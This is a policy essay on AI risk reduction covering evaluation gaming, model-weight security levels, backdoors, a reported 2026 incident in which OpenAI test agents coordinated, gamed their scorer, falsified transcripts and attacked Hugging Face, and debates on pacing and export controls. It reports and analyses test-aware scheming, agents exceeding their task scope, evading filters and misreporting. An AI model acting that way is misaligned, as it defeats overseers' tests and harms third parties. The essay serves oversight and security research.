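Some models behave better when they recognise a test. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 to stop withholding or distorting information that its task called for. The rate of this behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but they warn that this may be partly because the model learned to recognise the tests. If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests.

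Records of ordinary use are less open to this problem, which is a good reason to report incidents and internal use as well as test scores. But these records can be enormous. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the investigators acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

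Governments have trouble hiring people who could do better. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to direct CAISI, then lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. The June draft would have given it one, along with $300 million over three years. Until similar legislation passes, an administration can reorganise CAISI, the main American testing body, at will, which gives good candidates reason to hesitate before joining.

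A shortage of independent experts also makes it easier for the industry to influence its overseers. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its work, and the companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against such commercial ties. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's classified AI assessments, since these centres don't depend on developers' money. This would remove one conflict of interest, although the centres would still depend on the agencies that fund them.

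The companies' main objection is that secrets could leak. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publications as late as 5 October, partly because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. The fear is reasonable, and it applies to governments too. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Losing a file on what every frontier model can do without its safeguards would be more dangerous. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the weights there, but they still have to store their findings somewhere.

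### Governments that misuse what they know

A government can also use its knowledge of AI to seize control of it or misuse it. If officials know which model is best at breaking into networks and who can switch off its restrictions, they know whom to pressure. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 are meant for assessment, but they also give an agency whose work includes spying access to new cyber capabilities. In a fully state-led AI project, officials would not even need to ask a company for access.

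In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company declined to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian". The Pentagon did not need secret test results to do this, so the episode doesn't show that reporting laws caused the harm. But fear of similar punishment might make a company hesitate to tell the government everything.

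One response is to send the reports to several branches of government and the public, so that no single office can suppress them or exploit them alone. If four offices receive an embarrassing report and each independently has a 30% chance of suppressing it, the chance that all four do is 0.8%. But if each office also has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, sharing it among four raises the chance of a leak to 18.5%.

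The offices therefore need different parts of the information. A testing institute needs the technical results, and the owner of a breached system needs to know how the agent got in. Legislators and an independent inspector need to know who can command the models, especially those the government uses. The public can have summaries, and incident details once the vulnerabilities are fixed. Mengesha's registry would similarly make scenarios public and restrict access to response plans, and it would have an independent panel with rotating members.

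The Australian case supports this reply. While officials were still investigating, the security chief at Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. That may have been sensible while the portal was vulnerable, but the detailed timeline became public in November only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the minister released them.

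Dividing the reports works only if some recipients are beyond the head of government's control. In the United States, these include Congress and the states. Trahan's office says that the FRONTIER Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies would have fewer sets of rules to follow, but state officials could lose their independent right to the information. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

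## Information security at AI developers

Each government office that receives a developer's test results is another place they could be stolen from. But the developers hold the most valuable secrets, and they face other problems besides theft.

| What to protect | What could go wrong | Pathways it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief copies the model and runs it without safeguards | Misuse, war |
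| Training methods | A rival builds an equally capable model sooner and more cheaply | Misuse, war, loss of control |
| The model's integrity | Someone secretly changes how the model behaves | Power grab, war |
| The boundary around a running model | The model enters systems it has no permission to use | Loss of control, accident |

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the work of developing it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model. A rival state could put a stolen model straight to military use, and the state it was stolen from might respond with sabotage.

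Training methods are harder to guard, because a researcher can give one away in conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a company two years behind that stole the leader's methods could match the leader's results with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. A leader that expects such theft has less reason to slow down for safety tests.

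A model can look normal after someone has tampered with it. It may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, warns that a foreign state could plant backdoors for use in wartime. An insider could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it would serve that person once an army or a government relied on it. Either kind of tampering can begin with the training data, much of which comes from outside the company. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, would require developers to screen this data but concede that today's best screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

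### RAND's five security levels

Nevo led the RAND study, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defines five security levels based on the attackers each level should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
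|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, an interface that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor, four layers |
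| SL5 | The few operations to which those states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to leave through a connection that carries one megabyte a second, yet the same connection could send users more than 100,000 words of text a second. Some of the experts called these limits very useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

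Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. RAND sorts its 38 attack methods into nine categories, including stolen passwords, break-ins and compromised suppliers. If, for illustration, an attacker had an independent 5% chance of success in each category, the chance of at least one success would be 37%. Closing off one category completely would lower it only to 34%.

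The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about what it takes to stop a determined state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The measures listed for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and a developer that has adopted every SL5 measure can't be sure of SL5 protection.

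### How far developers have to go

Developers don't publish which security level they have reached. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, pointed this out in the 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A year later, Nevo wrote that the United States was still years from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that security at frontier developers was far below the level needed to withstand attacks by such states, and warned that replacing foreign suppliers of vulnerable components would take years.

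Some of these judgements come from people who are working to achieve SL5, so they may be too pessimistic. But OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security both contributed to the draft standard, which suggests the companies also see a gap.

The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues would put AI development on a network with no outside connections and keep the weights in sealed enclaves on that network, each within a single building. Two people would have to approve each critical operation. Staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might prevent training one model across several sites. Current commercial chips lack some of the protection the design needs, and manufacturers would take years to add it.

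Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and says that no existing site would be adequate. A cheaper start would be small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. The government could move a model there in an emergency if tests showed it was unexpectedly dangerous.

The Security Level 5 Taskforce wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) within six months of deciding to do so. A company that waits for a dangerous model before deciding would leave that model exposed for up to six months. The organisers predict in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) that on the current path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The draft SL5 standard names automated research as a primary reason for needing that level.

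Companies have too little reason to pay for all this security themselves. Nevo points out that if a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't. Requiring the same security of every company would remove this second problem, since competitors would bear the cost too.

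Protecting methods as well as weights would change how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the two highest levels of protection could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. The lower levels mostly require good habits, such as limiting who sees what, but a supplier's weak security can undermine even these. In *AI #192*, the commentator thezvi reports that ethical hackers testing Anthropic's defences got into its internal chat through flaws in other companies' products. Internal chat is likely to contain information about training methods.

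SL3 looks like the best value for now. It protects against theft by criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees, so it should prevent much of the misuse that could follow, and a company can introduce it without rebuilding its data centres. SL4 and SL5 matter more for reducing the risks from war and from the race between states. They also take so long to build that preparation has to start before anyone is sure they are needed.

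### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, using tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another or the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the non-profit Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

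Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers days later. The attack wound down once many agents' runs had ended, so nobody lost control of them permanently. It was closer to an accident, but the agents showed some of the behaviour people fear in a loss of control. Anthropic's models had also escaped internal tests, so the problem wasn't confined to one company.

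Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs of models breaking out of test environments that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. Better containment would have helped, as would agents that stopped when they recognised that an action was out of bounds.

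OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use and that was running with reduced safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. METR and Redwood did not check this claim. If it is true, OpenAI was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than its own, and extending the same monitoring to internal tests would be an easy improvement. OpenAI plans to monitor its research systems more closely and to restrict what agents can reach from them.

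Defences against theft only partly contain AI agents. A limit on outgoing data can stop terabytes of weights from leaving, but an agent can attack another company while sending very little data. Disconnecting the network completely would block both, but some agents need the internet to do useful work. Developers have to restrict which outside systems those agents can reach and monitor what they do there.

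The developer also needs records that an agent can't change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. RAND's SL4 already calls for hardware protection of monitoring logs to guard against human intruders. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as an insider threat and expect many of the same defences to work against it, but they leave AI-specific measures for a later version.

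### A lead that nobody can steal

Security also affects how much time developers have for safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. An American developer could therefore spend three extra months testing a model and still be ahead. If a rival stole the finished weights, the lead would disappear at once.

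The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much theft could raise the risk of disaster by narrowing a developer's lead. In the model, a leader racing a bitter enemy accepts a 70% chance of disaster when 0.3 ahead and a 90% chance when only 0.1 ahead, so theft that narrowed the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would add 20 percentage points.

Protecting the weights isn't enough to preserve a lead, because rivals can copy a model without breaking into a data centre. They can use distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Limiting how many questions one account can ask helps, but a determined company can open many accounts, and very tight limits would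 drive away honest customers.

Limits on access to models depend on security even more directly. A government might allow only vetted laboratories to use a model that can design pathogens. If the weights leaked, nobody could enforce that rule or take the copies back. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

Still, a developer with a secure lead could use the time to pull further ahead instead of being more cautious. Rivals that can't copy a project or find out what it is doing may also fear it more and be more willing to sabotage it. And if the leading developer wants to seize power, theft by a rival might be one of the few things that would stop it. Security is therefore most likely to lower total risk when the leader also faces rules on testing and outsiders can check whether it follows them.

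### Secrecy and scrutiny

Secrecy makes it easier for a developer to hide its own conduct. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the earlier training in which the behaviour first appeared. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

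METR took no payment for the work, but it admits that some of its drafting and editing choices reflected a concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This concern is understandable because METR depends on invitations, but a public body with a legal right to investigate would not have it.

Strict security also hinders outside research. Under the draft standard, work that needs direct access to the weights, including research into how a model works internally, would take place only inside the enclaves. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. An academic who doubted a company's safety claims would need that company's permission to test them.

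The same restrictions can protect insiders who are planning a power grab. If each team knows only its own part of a project, hardly anyone can notice that a model has a secret loyalty. Monitoring that catches spies can also catch whistleblowers. Security against foreign thieves also offers little protection against a developer's own government. RAND mostly assumes foreign attackers in its analysis, and warns that developers have a much harder task in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. RAND also expects that SL5 would require help from the national security community, which would bring the most capable models closer to government agencies.

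Requiring two people's approval reduces the danger from insiders without hiding anything from the public. Suppose 50 people can each change a model alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of wanting to sabotage it. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 40%. If every change needs two people, sabotage takes at least two saboteurs, and the chance that there are two or more is about 9%. Also restricting access to ten people lowers that chance to 0.4%. But a chief executive who can order two subordinates to approve a change defeats the rule. For models that a government or an army relies on, one of the approvals should come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

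Outsiders can also study a model without being able to copy it. Under RAND's SL3, staff work through an interface that makes copying difficult. An outside researcher could submit an experiment through a similar interface, have it run inside the enclave and receive the results after a security check. The developer shouldn't decide alone which experiments run, because it could refuse the ones most likely to embarrass it.

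Tampering with a model is easier to detect if an inspector keeps its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Chips that can prove what they are running could then show that customers are using the same model that passed the tests, without revealing the weights to the inspector. This check can't detect a backdoor that was in the model before the tests.

Investigators can tell the public a great deal without revealing technical secrets. METR's report on Hugging Face opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. This lets readers judge how far to trust the findings even though they can't see what was removed.

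It is harder to justify letting the company choose what to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to trace serious misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months and would require deep access. A reader commenting on the report's LessWrong forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, goes further and wants investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after air crashes, by law if companies refuse it. Vetted investigators could do this work inside a secure site, so stronger security does not justify letting a developer choose which weeks they examine.

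None of these measures applies to a model whose developer has published the weights. RAND notes that guarding individual copies of such a model no longer serves a purpose. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. If they keep publishing weights and stay about six months behind American companies, even perfect security at those companies would keep a dangerous capability from terrorists for only about six months.

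## Slower development and slower spread of AI capabilities

A six-month delay helps only if people use it to prepare. How long they have depends on three speeds, which debates about slowing AI often merge:

- frontier speed, how fast the most capable models improve;
- catch-up speed, how fast others match those models;
- adoption speed, how fast companies, governments and the public put AI to use.

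A policy can lower one of these and leave the other two alone, so "slowing AI" can mean very different things for each pathway.

| What slows down | Pathways it helps most with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier | Loss of control, misuse | Harm from models that already exist |
| Catch-up | Misuse | Loss of control inside the leading company; a power grab by whoever is ahead |
| Adoption | Accidents, war, power grabs | Models that only their developer uses |

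Slowing how quickly others catch up with a leading AI company does little to prevent loss of control inside that company. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that only OpenAI's staff could use, so restricting access to it did not prevent the attack.

Elon Musk thinks AI research is unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's article *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. That would slow adoption and make it harder for other developers to catch up, while the most advanced models kept improving at the same pace. Companies would then have models well beyond anything outsiders had seen, and could use them to build the next ones.

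### The adaptation buffer

Suppose a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, and at first only its developer can run it. Some months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so electricity companies can repair their systems and plan for recovery.

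If preparation takes longer than the buffer, attackers have the capability before defenders are ready:

exposure = preparation time − buffer,

or zero if the buffer is longer. With a buffer of four months and an invented preparation time of 10 months, exposure is six months. Doubling the buffer reduces it to two months, and halving the preparation time reduces it to one.

Toner also recommends better forecasting, which lets defenders start sooner. If tests show that a capability is three months away and defenders start immediately, exposure falls from six months to three. If they start three months after the capability appears, exposure rises to nine months.

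The speed of frontier development also matters, because the same people may have to prepare for one threat after another. Suppose a new threat appears every four months and each takes the same team 10 months to prepare for. Exposure is six months for the first threat, 12 for the second and 18 for the third, because the team falls further behind each time. If threats appeared every eight months instead, exposure would be six, eight and 10 months. Slowing the frontier therefore reduces misuse even if others catch up as quickly as before. Toner is pessimistic about a future in which several such threats arrive within a few years.

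She limits her argument to misuse. People have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer before the capability spreads may come too late to prevent loss of control, because the danger can begin with the first developer.

### How far behind open models are

The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

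Open-weight models' average lag behind the frontier on general benchmarks may not apply to a particular danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills directly, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to 10 for models from most of 2025. If preparation takes 10 months, exposure would now last three to six months, up from zero to four.

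The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The higher one comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the higher figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results are a better guide to how models compare than to how much damage the models could do.

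AISI does not assume that the lag will stay this short. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking, and open models may take longer to match them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, though, so this doesn't establish that the lag has grown.

### Staged release and withheld weights

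In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access later. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students published their own replica of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. Because GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, its uneventful release doesn't show how much harm a delay can prevent.

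A developer that withholds a model's weights can monitor users, ban those who misuse the model, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. The refusals it trained into the model don't help much either. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

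Price is not much of a barrier to using open models. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model is less capable.

Even if every leading developer kept its weights private, others would eventually reach the same level, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of three to 60 a year. If computing prices stayed the same, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate. Distillation can lower the cost of catching up further.

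Toner therefore distinguishes limits on the frontier from limits on a fixed capability. Frontier models currently need huge clusters, which governments can find. But the computing power needed for AI to help someone make a particular virus keeps falling, so a permanent restriction has to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a bomb that needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. She still supports short delays, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open ones catch up.

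*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that restrictions become less practical as more companies develop advanced AI, and that they obstruct beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

### Chip export controls

Export controls slow countries that are trying to catch up in AI. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in foreign data centres. A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to keep companies from using this remote access to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

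Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s, which is a low threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, adds that existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its category for exports of model weights. The government had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

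The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it could use to train frontier models. In its model, blocking each additional tenth of this rented power delays China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require blocking roughly half of it.

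The rule might block much less. It exempts computing power used only to recommend content, and officials may struggle to tell how a company like ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is using the chips it rents. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Intermediaries have already helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly.

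A six-month delay in computing power would delay capability by less than six months, because Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal them. The rule may give them more reason to do both.

Export controls hardly affect terrorists directly because, as Toner points out, they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so slowing those developers could lengthen the buffer for everyone. If a six-month computing delay set back open models' capabilities by two months, the buffer in the example would grow from four months to six, and exposure would fall from six months to four.

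Chip controls also strain diplomatic relations. Global Times quotes a Chinese trade researcher who warned that the two countries had to manage their dispute over the rule to keep relations from deteriorating. If the controls make war more likely or end talks about AI incidents, they could raise total risk even while they reduce misuse.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading American companies also slowed some of their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

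OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

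These pauses are evidence that companies will interrupt valuable work after a serious incident. They are weaker evidence that companies can slow down for a year, since each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its competitors could carry on. It is also unclear how much the pauses delayed later models.

### Pacing the frontier

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

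Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. His essay links the term to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees. He wants companies to admit evaluators first, and then companies in democratic countries to coordinate on standards and speed. Finally, he wants governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, which would depend on verification. Companies may need government support for the second step because some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

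Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers now have such behaviour to study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

The value of the extra time depends on whether safety research slows down too. Suppose that making very powerful AI safe needs 24 months of work at today's pace, and such AI is 12 months away. Halving the speed of frontier development would give researchers the full 24 months. But if half of their progress comes from studying newer models, their pace would fall to three quarters of today's and they would finish 18 months of work, still more than the 12 they would finish without the slowdown.

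In November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of frontier development. They would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people holding them back. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The commentator Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. Zvi also thinks Anthropic makes others hurry by staying near the front, even if it sets a better example than they do.

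A limit on the speed of AI development has to be based on something measurable. A cap on training runs would miss improvements from better algorithms, and the share of research done by AI, another possible measure, is hard to define. A minimum period for outside testing before a company uses a new model internally looks easier to check, because evaluators inside the company could see when the period started. This requirement would also cover the models most relevant to loss of control.

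### What a careful developer can afford

The usual objection is that a slowdown lets someone less careful take the lead. 80,000 Hours puts American developers' lead over Chinese developers at about six and a half months. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese kept theirs, the Chinese would catch up after 13 months. In that time the Americans would have made six and a half months of progress at their old pace, so the slowdown would have gained them six and a half months. A gentler slowdown would last longer before the Chinese caught up, but would gain the same total.

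A country that slows down alone can therefore gain no more time than its lead before a rival passes it, and that lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Even if export controls added six months, the lead in capability would be only just over a year. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and would probably slow down too. But a single company can gain less time than a country, since its closest competitor may be only weeks behind.

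The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports limits on chips and distillation to keep that from happening. People who think Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, or that a power grab in Washington is just as likely, will worry less about losing the lead.

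Lack of political support is another obstacle. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal but Trump rejected it, and that Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials have some reason for suspicion, because under Amodei's plan China would cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting its access to chips.

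### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. They expect important uses of AI to spread over decades too, which would give society time to adapt even if the models improve quickly. They also oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

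One proposal is to spend the time gained from slower AI development and spread on resilience. A hospital with secure computers and good backups has some protection whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or none at all. Restricting access to models, by contrast, can fail completely as soon as one model leaks. It also leaves society relying on a few models, so a single flaw could affect everyone, and it concentrates power in the companies that own them.

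*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military force, even though bomb makers depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. People who copy published AI model weights don't need any comparable material.

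These are good arguments against permanent restrictions on misuse. They are less convincing against short delays, because building resilience takes time, which a delay provides. They are also weak if a hostile AI system can get around whatever defences people build.

Slow adoption doesn't necessarily favour defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes the reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. If attackers adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor forecast would leave hospitals exposed for years.

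But restricting models can also slow defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. If developers had withheld all such weights, Hugging Face would have needed another company's permission to use a comparable model. Giving defenders early access could reduce this problem, but small organisations may not get it.

Slowing frontier AI development or adoption also delays benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI medicine would save a million lives a year, and a slowdown delayed it by a year. To save as many lives in expectation as the delay would lose, the slowdown would need to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, or the chance of one that would kill 10 million by 10 points. A year's delay is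 therefore much easier to justify as protection against global catastrophe than against even a very deadly attack.

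## Using AI for defence

A slowdown that covers all AI holds back protective uses along with dangerous ones. Differential technology development is meant to avoid this by speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that raise it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety research, but warns that the coordination this requires may be hard to achieve. Coordination is mostly needed for slowing technologies down, since one government or charity can pay for better defences without anyone else's agreement.

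Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin favours technologies that protect people more than they threaten them. P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism* adds that he sees decentralisation as a defence in itself, because it keeps any single group from becoming powerful enough to threaten the rest.

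Secure software lowers risk across several catastrophe pathways. A hospital that fixes a vulnerability in its network keeps out ransomware gangs, foreign intelligence services and escaped AI agents alike. A criminal could just as easily have used the flaw that let OpenAI's agent run commands on the Australian Medicare portal. Secure systems also make war a little less likely, because fewer intrusions mean fewer chances for a government to mistake an accident for an attack. An AI system that people had lost control of would need computers to run on and accounts to pay for them, so good security would limit how far it could spread, though it would not stop the system from persuading people to help it.

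### The patching chain

To close a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix and ship it, and then users have to install the fix. Suppose a company can find 100 flaws a month, confirm 60, and write and ship 20 fixes, while its customers can install 15. The customers then become safe from only 15 more flaws each month. Finding 1,000 flaws a month or hiring twice as many programmers wouldn't change that. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) therefore shifts attention from discovery to how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they know about.

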